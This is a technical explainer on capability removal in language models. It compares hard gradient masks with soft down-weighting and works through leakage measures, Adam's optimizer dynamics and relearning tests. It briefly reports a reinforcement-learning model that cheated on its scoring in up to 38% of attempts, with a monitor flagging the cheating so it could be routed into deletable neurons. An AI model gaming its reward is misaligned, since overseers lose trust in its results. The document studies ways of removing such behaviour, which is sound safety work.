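# Hard Masking versus Soft Down-Weighting When Training to Localize or Remove Capabilities

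## What do hard masks and soft weights act on, and how is leakage measured?

Hard masking and soft down-weighting are two ways of limiting what a neural network learns, stores or passes on. Both multiply a quantity inside the network by a number. A hard mask uses 0 or 1, so the quantity either becomes zero or stays unchanged. Soft down-weighting uses a number strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.1. Developers use these methods when they want a model to lack one capability, such as detailed knowledge of virology, and keep the rest. They need to know whether multiplying by 0.1 removes the capability nearly as well as multiplying by 0, or lets enough through for the model to keep it.

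A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, the network turns an input (for a language model, the text so far) into a prediction, computing intermediate values called activations along the way. A loss function then scores how wrong the prediction is. In the backward pass, backpropagation works from the loss towards the input and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a parameter θ with gradient g becomes θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

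To remove a capability, researchers divide the training examples into forget data, which demonstrate that capability, and retain data, which cover everything the model should keep. The most direct method is data filtering, which means leaving out the forget data and training on the rest. Filtering fails where labels are missing, because the model learns from every forget example left in the data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on all the data but steers what the network learns from forget data into a reserved group of parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which is called ablation. The remaining parameters are the shared parameters, and any forget-data capability or information still in them is leakage.

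### Three places for a multiplier

A multiplier can act on gradients, on weights or on activations, and the same number means something different in each place.

| Multiplier | On a gradient | On a weight | On an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary learning | The weight as training left it | The full signal |
| 0.1 | Learning continues, in steps a tenth as large | A tenth of the size, with the pattern intact | A faint copy of the signal reaches later layers |
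| 0 | These examples teach this parameter nothing | The stored value is gone | Nothing reaches later layers by this route |
| Negative | The parameter moves so as to raise the loss | The weight pushes the opposite way | The signal arrives with its sign reversed |

The gradient column describes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, which complicates the entry for 0.1.

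A multiplier on gradients controls what the network learns where, and Cloud and colleagues give the general rule. They treat the network as a graph in which each node v feeds its output along edges to later nodes u. Every training example i comes with a weight α for every edge, and the backward pass computes

$$g_i(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{v \to u} \; g_i(u) \; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here g_i(v) is the routed gradient of the loss at node v for example i. The sum runs over the nodes u that v feeds, and the calculation starts from a value of 1 at the loss. When every α equals 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass is unchanged, so the network still uses all its parameters to make each prediction. Because the rule is recursive, the weights multiply along a path. Two successive edges at 0.1 let through 0.01 of the gradient, and a single 0 blocks the path completely, though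 gradient can still reach the same parameter through other paths.

In code, the rule takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The `detach()` call is a stop-gradient: it returns the activation's value, but backpropagation treats that value as a constant. The two terms always add up to the original activation, so the forward pass does not change. Only the first term carries a gradient, which is `mask` times the usual one. The mask does not have to be 0 or 1. A mask of 0.1 leaves the activation unchanged (0.1 + 0.9 = 1) and multiplies the gradient by 0.1. A mask of −0.75 also leaves the activation unchanged (−0.75 + 1.75 = 1), but it reverses the gradient and shrinks it by a quarter.

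The definition of gradient routing allows any real number as a weight. Cloud and colleagues mostly use binary masks, but in an experiment on children's stories they set the weight to −0.75 for tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur only in forget stories, such as "tree". For tokens common to both kinds of story, they interpolated between −0.75 and 1. "Bird", which is more common in forget stories, gets a weight of about 0.27, which is soft down-weighting within the original method. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight above 1. The researchers add two sets of neurons to a language model, one to keep and one to delete, and train it by trial and error while a monitor flags attempts to cheat the scoring. On flagged attempts, the set to keep receives gradient weight 0 and the set to delete receives 2. An 8-billion-parameter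 model trained this way cheated on up to 38% of attempts with both sets present, and almost never after the researchers deleted the second set.

The effect of a hard mask also depends on where in the backward pass it zeroes the gradient. Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at activations, which cuts off the learning signal to everything upstream on that path. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the gradients of parameters instead. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally on forget data and then discards those for the shared parameters, so the removable parameters receive the same gradient as in ordinary training.

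A multiplier on weights changes what the network stores. SGTM also uses this kind of multiplier, setting the removable parameters to zero during the forward pass on part of the retain data so that the shared parameters learn to work without them. After training, it sets the removable parameters to zero permanently. A soft multiplier would be reversible, because shrinking a block of weights to a tenth preserves the ratios between them, and multiplying the block by ten restores the original. The original weights cannot be recovered from a block of zeros, though other parts of the network may still hold related information.

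Activations carry what one part of the network passes on to the next. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models in which each layer has a large core and several small modules, one per sensitive subject. Their method, GRAM, multiplies each module's output by 0 or 1. After training, they replaced that switch with a dial t between 0 and 1:

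$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = \text{core}(x) + t \cdot \text{aux}(x)$$

As t increased from 0, performance on the module's subject rose steadily from its ablated level to about that of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed flat. An intermediate t therefore leaves part of the capability in place, which suits a developer who wants to grant partial access but is a poor substitute for removal.

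An activation multiplier t applied to a module's output during training also scales the gradient, because the derivative of t·aux(x) with respect to the module's parameters contains the factor t. A gradient mask leaves the forward pass unchanged. Scaling a module's output by t has the same effect as scaling its last linear layer by t, but an operator can reset the multiplier for the next request, whereas a change to the stored weights remains in the model file when it is copied.

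### Masks that people set and masks that training finds

In most of these cases, the developer sets the rule for the multiplier before training. Each example's label selects a mask the developer has written, and training never adjusts it. Cloud and colleagues compare designing these masks to choosing a network architecture, because in both cases developers rely on small trial runs and intuition about how networks learn.

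Other methods use an algorithm to choose which parameters serve each task. PackNet, a 2018 technique for teaching one network several tasks in turn, zeroes the parameters that aren't needed for earlier tasks and retrains them on the next one. Piggyback, from the same year, keeps the network's weights fixed, learns a mask over them for each new task, and then rounds the mask to binary values. Cloud and colleagues distinguish their method, gradient routing, from these because the user chooses where a capability will sit and so knows its location in advance.

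Learned hard masks need a gradient of their own, unlike fixed masks. A step from 0 to 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training has to rely on a workaround such as the straight-through estimator, which replaces that derivative with a smooth substitute. Any harm from the workaround is therefore evidence only against learned hard masks.

Some systems use both hard masks and soft weights. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two expert modules to walk to either of two kinds of square on a small grid. A gating network learned to output a number between 0 and 1 that blended the experts' outputs, which amounts to a soft multiplier on activations. Where labels were available, the researchers used them to select fixed hard masks on the experts' gradients. For evaluation, they fixed the gate at 1, which cut off the unwanted expert completely.

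### Loss on forget data, and why it misleads

The easiest way to measure leakage is to compute the loss on forget data after ablation. For a language model, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text. A high forget loss means that the model predicts such text badly, but it may still have the capability.

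High loss on forget data can also result from general damage to the model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens in a 0.7-billion-parameter model and then ablated the reserved region. Loss rose by 1.69 on the virology forget data and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text, so those figures alone indicate general damage. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and afterwards on two virology documents, which left virology loss 0.18 above its starting point and web-text loss 0.03 above. That gap points towards removal, although the web-text retraining used more data, with 32 steps of 128 passages each against 20 steps on the same two virology documents. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a variant without the component that protects general ability scored low on extraction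 of forget data but also had a utility score of zero, so the low extraction score is not evidence of selective removal.

Bad calibration can also inflate the figure. Ablation may push the probabilities of the relevant tokens below chance, and a trivial correction would then remove much of the loss. Shilov and colleagues therefore fit one offset per vocabulary item after ablation, with 100 times more weight on retain loss than on forget loss, and report the loss that remains. They also plotted the loss on each token for a model trained on Wikipedia with biology as the forget data, and found that the increase was spread across biology text rather than caused by a few extreme tokens. They compare methods at equal retain loss, so that a method doesn't score better by making the model worse overall.

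Even a clean loss figure is hard to read, because a drop from 10 to 9 takes far less training than a drop from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on a given subject as training proceeds, and fit the curve

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants (this α has nothing to do with the routing weight). Reading the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of baseline steps. The compute ratio divides the steps that match the tested model's loss by the steps that match the baseline's own final loss. If a model with its virology module ablated predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 30% of the way through training, its compute ratio on virology is 0.3.

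Complete removal would ideally give a ratio of 0, but no realistic method reaches it, because general knowledge of language helps with every subject. In a small experiment on children's stories, a filtered model that never saw stories about deadlines still reached 0.65 on them, and GRAM with the matching module ablated reached 0.61. It is therefore more sensible to compare a method with the filtered model's score than with 0. Shilov and colleagues express the same idea as a compute penalty, which is the share of the baseline's compute that was not needed to match a model's result. Their Wikipedia model had a penalty of 99% on biology, compared with 95% and 96% for two versions of filtering, but it also had a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge.

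### Three tests that look past the output

A model can fail to use information that it still holds. One way to check for this is to train a new decoder to recover the information from the kept part alone. Cloud and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, which compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images from it. Gradient masks routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and a penalty on large code values encouraged the halves to specialize. The researchers then trained a new decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct every digit from the half meant for 5–9. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, where it produced nearly the same blur each time.

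This test sets a stricter standard than filtering does. When the researchers trained a plain autoencoder on 5–9 only, without the penalty, a decoder could still reconstruct the digits 0–4 from its code with an error of 0.08. The two groups of digits share strokes, such as those common to 3 and 8. Successful reconstruction therefore proves that the code contains the information, but not that it came from the forget data. If reconstruction fails, the information may still be present, and a different decoder or more training might recover it.

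A relearning test fine-tunes the finished model on forget data and measures how quickly the capability returns. Shilov and colleagues count the steps, each with about 260,000 forget tokens, until forget loss falls to the level of a model trained on all the data. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a fully trained model's internal representations of forget data, took 50 steps. SGTM and a model trained on strictly filtered data each took 350, and a model trained on more loosely filtered data took 325. Roland and colleagues instead fix the amount of fine-tuning data at 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and convert the best loss reached into a compute ratio, which they call elicited forget. An unlearning method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on forget data did well on plain forget loss but poorly on elicited forget, because fine-tuning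 mostly reversed its effect.

Slow relearning doesn't necessarily show that knowledge was removed, since a generally weaker model also learns slowly. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their loss on general knowledge matched SGTM's, and then fine-tuned them. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn as the loosely filtered model. Its forget loss fell faster at the start, however, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the biology knowledge had been removed only superficially.

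Equivalent token exposure puts leakage in units of training data. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the retain data plus growing amounts of forget data, which gave them a curve from forget tokens seen to forget loss. For a model trained with SGTM and then ablated, they look up its forget loss on that curve and read off the number of tokens. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run:

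$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens that give an ordinary model the same forget loss}}{\text{unlabelled forget tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

Their worked example is a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English (retain) and Spanish (forget). They withheld the label from 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, and the model trained on that text without a mask. After ablation, its loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on every unlabelled token.

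The 0.007 applies to one model size and one labelling rate. Its numerator counts Spanish knowledge from any source, including whatever got past the mask from the labelled 80%, so the ratio doesn't show how much leakage came from missed labels and how much from an imperfect mask. The researchers also skipped the calibration step here, so if ablation inflated the loss on Spanish, the matching token count and the leakage estimate would both be too low. Where a dangerous capability takes little data to learn, a developer should look at the 965,000 tokens before the ratio.

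## Does a small gradient weight stop learning or only slow it?

A gradient weight of 0.01 reduces the gradient from each forget example to a hundredth of its size, but the model still receives these gradients throughout a run of many thousands of steps. Whether it eventually learns the full capability depends on which other gradients reach the same parameter and on how the optimizer turns gradients into steps. A model with one or two parameters is enough to work out both effects.

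### Plain gradient descent

Suppose that a parameter w starts at 0 and that the loss on forget data is (w − 1)²/2. The loss is lowest at w = 1, so w measures how much of the capability the parameter has learned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The gradient is w − 1. With learning rate η and gradient weight α, each step changes w to w − ηα(w − 1), so the error remaining after t steps is

$$1 - w_t = (1 - \eta\alpha)^t$$

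With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient weight of 0.01, the fraction of the error remaining after t steps is 0.999^t, which is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. With a gradient weight of 1, the error falls below 1% of its initial value in 44 steps. With a gradient weight of 0, w stays at 0 however long training lasts.

The small weight therefore makes learning about a hundred times slower but doesn't change the value w converges to. When ηα is small, the error is close to e^(−ηαt), so it depends on the gradient weight and the number of steps only through their product. Training for 100,000 steps at weight 0.01 moves this parameter about as far as 1,000 ordinary steps would, so soft down-weighting works like stopping early on the forget data. A short run can look like removal because after 100 steps at weight 0.01, w has reached only 0.095.

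A real model learns different things at different speeds. Suppose the forget loss is h(w − 1)²/2, where h measures how steeply the loss curves. With learning rate η and gradient weight α, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηαh. A fact that appears in one forget example in a thousand contributes about a thousandth as much curvature to the average loss. At weight 0.01, the model would have learned about a tenth of such a fact after 100,000 steps, long after it had fully learned the patterns common to all forget data. A small weight can therefore hold back rare details while the model still learns the general patterns of a subject.

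### Retain data that pulls the other way

So far, nothing has opposed the forget gradient. Now add retain data whose loss is rw²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and give it a gradient weight of 1. The number r sets how strongly the retain data pulls w back to 0. The two gradients cancel when α(w − 1) + rw = 0, so w settles at

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + r}$$

With α = 0.01 and r = 1, the final value of w is about 0.0099. The parameter comes within 1% of that value in about 50 steps, and further training doesn't change it. The table gives the final value for other combinations of α and r.

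| Pull of the retain data (r) | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

Leakage through a soft weight therefore depends on how strongly retain data opposes the forget gradient, relative to α. For many facts, there is probably little or no opposition. A passage about cooking produces almost no gradient for or against a statement about how a virus enters a cell, so r is close to 0 for the parameters that store that statement. Retain data can also pull w towards 1, as when two groups of handwritten digits share strokes. Then w ends at 1 even with a hard mask, because training on the retain data is enough to move it there.

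In gradient routing, removable parameters also learn the forget data, which limits how much the shared parameters learn. Let the model's output be w + u, where w is shared and u is removable, and let the forget loss be (w + u − 1)²/2. Both parameters have the same gradient, but the soft weight multiplies w's by α, so w moves α times as far as u at each step. If both start at zero, w reaches α/(1 + α) when w + u = 1. The gradient is then zero, so further training doesn't change w. At α = 0.01, deleting u therefore leaves about 1% of the capability, however long training lasted.

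This protection works only if the removable part is large enough and learns fast enough. If u could not rise above 0.6, w would slowly learn the remaining 0.4 at any positive gradient weight.

### Adam cancels a constant factor

Language-model developers rarely use plain gradient descent. Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues and Ward and colleagues all train with AdamW, a version of the optimizer Adam with a different form of weight decay. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then divides one by the square root of the other:

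$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here g is the current gradient, β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages last, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects m and v for having started at zero, which does not affect the argument.)

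Multiplying every gradient of a parameter by 0.01 multiplies Adam's m by 0.01 and its v by 0.0001. Adam divides m by the square root of v, so the factor of 0.01 cancels and the step stays the same size. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, Adam brings w to 1 in about a dozen steps whether the gradient weight is 1 or 0.01. Plain gradient descent needed thousands of steps with a weight of 0.01.

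Only ε limits this. If a parameter's gradients are around 10⁻³, a weight of 0.01 brings them to 10⁻⁵, still a thousand times larger than ε, and the step shrinks by about 0.1%. If they are around 10⁻⁶, the same weight brings them down to about ε, and the step is about half its usual size. A weight of exactly 0 makes m zero, so there is no step. On a parameter that only forget data updates, Adam therefore takes close to its usual step at almost any weight above 0.

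The cancellation needs the factor to apply to the parameter's whole gradient. Suppose instead that retain gradients also reach the parameter, averaging to zero but varying from batch to batch with a typical size σ, while forget data adds a steady gradient f with weight α. Then m averages αf and v averages σ² + α²f², so the average step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{\alpha f}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \alpha^2 f^2}}$$

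With f = 1, σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the step is 0.01η, and the gradient weight works as it does in plain gradient descent. With σ = 0.001, the step is 0.995η, and the weight has almost no effect. Soft down-weighting under Adam is therefore weakest on parameters that retain data barely updates, which are also the parameters where retain data is least likely to counteract learning from the forget data.

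Gradient clipping can also change how much a soft weight shrinks the gradient. Roland and colleagues scale down any gradient whose overall length exceeds 1. If a batch containing only forget data produced a gradient of length 50, clipping would reduce it to 1. A weight of 0.01, applied before clipping, would reduce it to 0.5, which is below the clipping threshold. The weight would therefore halve the gradient that reaches the optimizer instead of dividing it by 100.

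### How GRAFT keeps the factor

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, gives flagged attempts a gradient weight of 0 on the neurons to keep and 2 on the neurons to delete. They encountered a problem with Adam, which would preserve the direction of the resulting gradients but undo the change in their overall size.

Suppose five of the ten attempts in a batch are flagged, and each attempt would give either set a gradient of 1 without routing. Averaged over the batch, the kept set's gradient is 0.5 and the other set's is 1.5. If every batch looks like this, ordinary Adam divides 0.5 by 0.5 and 1.5 by 1.5, so both sets take full steps, as they would without routing. The flagged attempts don't contribute to the kept set's gradient, but the kept set learns from the five unflagged attempts at double strength, and some of those may contain cheating that the monitor missed.

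GRAFT's correction computes m from the routed gradient g and v from the unrouted gradient ḡ, in which every weight is 1:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^{\,2}$$

In the example, ḡ is 1 for both sets, so the kept set takes half a step and the other set takes one and a half. These add up to two full steps, the same as without routing. This balance holds when the two sets have the same number of parameters. Ward and colleagues chose the weight of 2 to preserve it. Without the doubling, flagged behaviour would receive less training pressure than unflagged behaviour, and the monitor would influence what the model learns much as a penalty does. They justify the correction with this argument about scale rather than a measured drop in cheating.

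The same correction would make a soft weight effective under Adam. In the model with a shared parameter w and a removable parameter u, ordinary Adam moves both equally at any positive weight, so each ends up with half the capability. If v is computed from the unweighted gradient, w again moves α times as far as u. The table shows how much of the capability remains in w after u is deleted.

| Gradient weight on w | Plain gradient descent | Ordinary Adam | Adam with v from the unweighted gradient |
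|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that no retain data reaches w. In a real network, noise from retain gradients would move the figures for ordinary Adam partway towards those for plain gradient descent.

### Movement without a gradient

A hard mask sets the current gradient to 0, but Adam's steps also depend on past gradients. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. both use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Suppose a parameter has received the same gradient for a long time, so it moves by the learning rate η at each step, and its gradient then drops to exactly 0. Adam's running average of gradients, m, is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and the square root of its running average of squared gradients, √v, by about 0.975. Each step is therefore about 0.92 times as long as the previous one, and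 together these leftover steps move the parameter as far as about 12 full steps would.

Whether the drift causes leakage depends on which gradients built up m. If the mask has blocked labelled forget data since the start of training, the m of a shared parameter contains no gradient from that data. On a masked batch, the parameter keeps moving in a direction set by earlier retain data (and any unlabelled data). The zeros also lower v, which makes the next few retain steps slightly longer, so the timing of forget batches affects how far a shared parameter moves, but their content has no effect. If a developer switches the mask on partway through training and keeps the old optimizer state, leakage does occur, because m still contains forget gradients that move the shared parameters for a few dozen more steps. Resetting m when the mask goes on prevents this.

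Drift has a larger effect on parameters that rarely receive a gradient. Suppose a removable module's data appears in one batch out of 100, and every such batch gives the same gradient. If the optimizer steps the module on all 100 batches, using a gradient of 0 on the other 99, the module moves by about 0.45η on its own batch and 5.8η in total, so more than 90% of its movement happens while the model is training on other data. If the optimizer steps the module only on its own batches, the module moves by η each time.

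Adam already keeps a separate m and v for every parameter, so giving each group of parameters its own optimizer does not by itself change the arithmetic. But it lets the developer skip a group completely, as Roland and colleagues do for modules that received no gradient. A skipped group does not drift or undergo weight decay, and zero gradients do not shrink its v. PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter whose gradient is `None` but still step one whose gradient is a tensor of zeros.

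Gradients can also mix before they reach the optimizer. Developers often split a large batch into smaller ones and sum their gradients before taking a step. Roland and colleagues point out that gradients with different routing cannot be separated once they are summed, so the mask has to be applied to each small batch before summing.

Weight decay also moves parameters that receive no gradient. At every step, AdamW shrinks each parameter by ηλ times its value, where λ is the decay strength. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia run, η peaks at 0.006 and λ is 0.1, so a step at the peak shrinks a parameter by 0.06%. After 1,000 such steps with no gradient, a parameter would be 45% smaller. Decay only moves parameters towards 0, so it cannot add information from the forget data to a shared parameter.

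An ordinary L2 penalty opposes a small forget gradient, as retain data does, but AdamW's weight decay has much less effect. The L2 penalty adds λw²/2 to the loss and so becomes part of the gradient, and w settles at α/(α + λ), or 0.091 for α = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. AdamW instead applies decay after the division by √v, so the decay term is at most 0.1 in the one-parameter model. A steady forget gradient produces a term of about 1 at any gradient weight well above ε, so w still ends up close to 1.

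### Evidence from importance weighting

Researchers have also tested small positive weights in importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by a constant, usually to correct for training data whose mix differs from the data the model will be used on. Multiplying an example's loss by 0.01 multiplies all its gradients by 0.01. This amounts to a soft gradient weight on every parameter, with no removable part of the model to absorb what is learned from the example.

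Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and counted how many test images each network labelled as dogs. The weights strongly affected this count early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the two. They also took a majority vote over nine random starts for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Networks with the same weighting but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the vote averages out some randomness, but they suggest that the weights had little lasting effect.

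The effect faded slowly. BERT, a language model that practitioners typically fine-tune for three or four passes, needed more than 100 passes on a paraphrase-recognition task before the networks with the most extreme weights settled. The effect faded under both Adam and plain gradient descent. In 2025, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* repeated some of the experiments on a smaller scale, with consistent results.

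By contrast, when Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and the shift remained at the end of training. Down-weighting the larger class by the same factor did not correct the shift. An omitted example has a weight of exactly 0, so the experiment directly compares zero and small positive weights, although in whole-network training rather than gradient routing.

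Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Their analysis starts from separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without a single error. Let z be an example's margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. Common classification losses fall off like e^(−z) when z is large, and an importance weight c only shifts that curve:

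$$c\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln c)}$$

A weight of 1/256 has the same effect as adding about 5.5 to the example's margin. On separable data, gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the parameters larger, so margins grow without limit and a shift of 5.5 matters less and less. A hard mask's weight of 0 corresponds to an infinite shift, which training cannot overcome. The proofs assume that every weight lies between 1/M and M for some M greater than 1, so they do not cover hard masks.

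Xu and colleagues prove that a linear model's parameters approach the same direction whatever the weights are. That direction gives the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/log t, so going from 1,000 steps to a million halves it. The bound also grows with M, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that networks with extreme weights converged most slowly. Xu and colleagues prove a narrower result for neural networks, that with a vanishingly small penalty on parameter size, the best solution reaches the same margin under any positive weights.

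Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the limit more simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. Extra copies do not move the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest points, although deleting the example can.

They also argue that the fading comes from the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. If the loss falls off like 1/z, where z is the margin, a weight of 1/256 has the same effect as multiplying the margin by 256, however large the margin grows. They tested such a loss on pictures of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and on photographs of faces, training every network until it fitted its training data perfectly. Importance weights consistently improved test accuracy with the new loss and had little effect with cross-entropy. Language models train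 on cross-entropy, so the fading remains relevant to them.

Several ordinary training choices keep the weights effective even with cross-entropy:

- Early stopping ends training before the margins have grown large. Wang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy with importance weights under both losses.
- An L2 penalty keeps the parameters from growing. With a coefficient of 0.001, Byrd and Lipton's networks still showed an effect of the weights after 1,000 passes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, brought back no such effect.
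- Batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not pin down.
- On data that the model cannot separate, some errors are unavoidable, and the weights decide which ones it makes. Xu and colleagues prove that a linear model then converges to a solution that depends on the weights.

Language-model pretraining differs from the cat-and-dog experiments in ways that favour soft weights. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. train for a single pass over the data, which corresponds to the early phase in which weights still matter. Text is also not separable, because the same words can continue in different ways.

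However, non-separable data helps only where forget data conflicts with retain data. Suppose a phrase occurs only in virology papers, and 70% of them continue it with one word and 30% with another. The prediction with the lowest loss is 70/30, even if every virology paper has a weight of 0.01, because the common factor cancels. Now suppose the phrase occurs just as often in retain data, where it is always followed by a third word. The best prediction then gives the two virology continuations a combined probability of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

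## What happens when forget data may update shared parameters a little?

Two groups have trained language models in which labelled forget data still changed the shared parameters. Cloud and colleagues multiplied the gradients by weights between −0.75 and 1, depending on the token. Roland and colleagues let full-sized gradients through on a randomly chosen share of the batches. Both groups compared their models with data filtering, and Roland and colleagues also varied the share while keeping the other settings fixed.

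### Fractional and negative weights on children's stories

Cloud and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 28 million parameters on 400,000 children's stories. The forget data were the stories containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total. They call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. First they added 64 neurons to the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in each of the first five layers. During training, tokens in forget stories updated the new neurons at weight 1 and the original neurons at a lower weight. They then deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage by fine-tuning on 64 retain stories, usually for one or two steps.

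The weight on the original neurons depends on how much more often a token occurs in forget stories than in retain stories. Each token gets a value c between 0 and 1, and its weight is

$$\alpha = c - 0.75\,(1 - c)$$

For "bird", c is 0.585, so the weight is 0.585 − 0.415 × 0.75 = 0.27. The last column of the table comes from the earlier model, which has a shared parameter w and a removable parameter u. In that model, plain gradient descent brings w to α/(1 + α).

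| Token | Per 10,000 tokens, forget stories | Per 10,000 tokens, retain stories | c | Weight α | Capability left in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.75 | −3 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.585 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| flew | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.810 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| find | 19.9 | 9.3 | 0.912 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| mom | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The −3 for "tree" results from a negative weight. Each time u rises by 1, w falls by 0.75, so their sum rises by only 0.25. The sum reaches its target of 1 when u is 4 and w is −3. Deleting u then leaves a forget loss of 8, compared with 0.5 for a model that never learned anything, because training moved the shared parameter w in the wrong direction. At a weight of −1 the sum would never move, and below −1 training would push it away from the target.

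Cloud and colleagues called this an "internal tug of war" and worried that it, rather than localization, explained the rise in forget loss after ablation. Their preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Compared with a model trained on filtered data, the ablated model had higher loss on the forget tokens they had not routed and lower loss on the ones they had. Suppression of the routed tokens should have produced the opposite pattern. However, some text generated by a similar model does look like suppression. One story contains "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a noun missing where "tree" would fit. Given a prompt about an oak tree, a filtered model wrote grammatical stories that treated the oak as a character, named Bob in one of them.

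The weights in the table also apply only to the shortest path to a neuron. Weights multiply along a path, so the gradient for "tree" is scaled by (−0.75)² ≈ 0.56 when it passes through two masked MLPs, and it regains its original sign. The attention layers, the embeddings and the last three MLPs had no mask of their own, so forget stories could update them too.

When some forget stories had no label, Expand, Route, Ablate raised forget loss more than filtering did, before and after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives approximate values from the published plot. With half the forget stories labelled, loss rose by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering. With a quarter labelled, it rose by about 0.25, compared with 0.15. With every forget story labelled, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. A control model with the same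 extra neurons but no routing barely changed when the researchers deleted those neurons, so the routing caused the effect.

Retain loss also rose in proportion to the amount of data routed. A reader commenting on the essay argues that this would be the deciding factor for leading AI companies, because they care most about performance. Cloud and colleagues list the mask weight among the settings that affect results, but they don't report runs that differ only in that weight. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether "bird" would have leaked less with a mask weight of 0 than with 0.27.

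### A weight of almost zero on virology

For the 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues set the weight on the original neurons to −5 × 10⁻⁸ for all 20 virology-related tokens, which is effectively a hard mask. Under plain gradient descent, all 10,000 training steps at this weight would together move a parameter about 0.0005 times as far as one ordinary step. Adam could not restore the lost size either, because a gradient of 10⁻³ would shrink to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. The step would be about 0.5% of its normal length even if no other data reached the parameter.

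The choice of tokens probably mattered more than the tiny weight. All the other words in the virology papers updated the original neurons at full strength. Even so, virology loss was still 0.18 higher after retraining, and 0.17 higher when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens. Routing a few words therefore affected predictions of the text around them.

### GRAM's random updates

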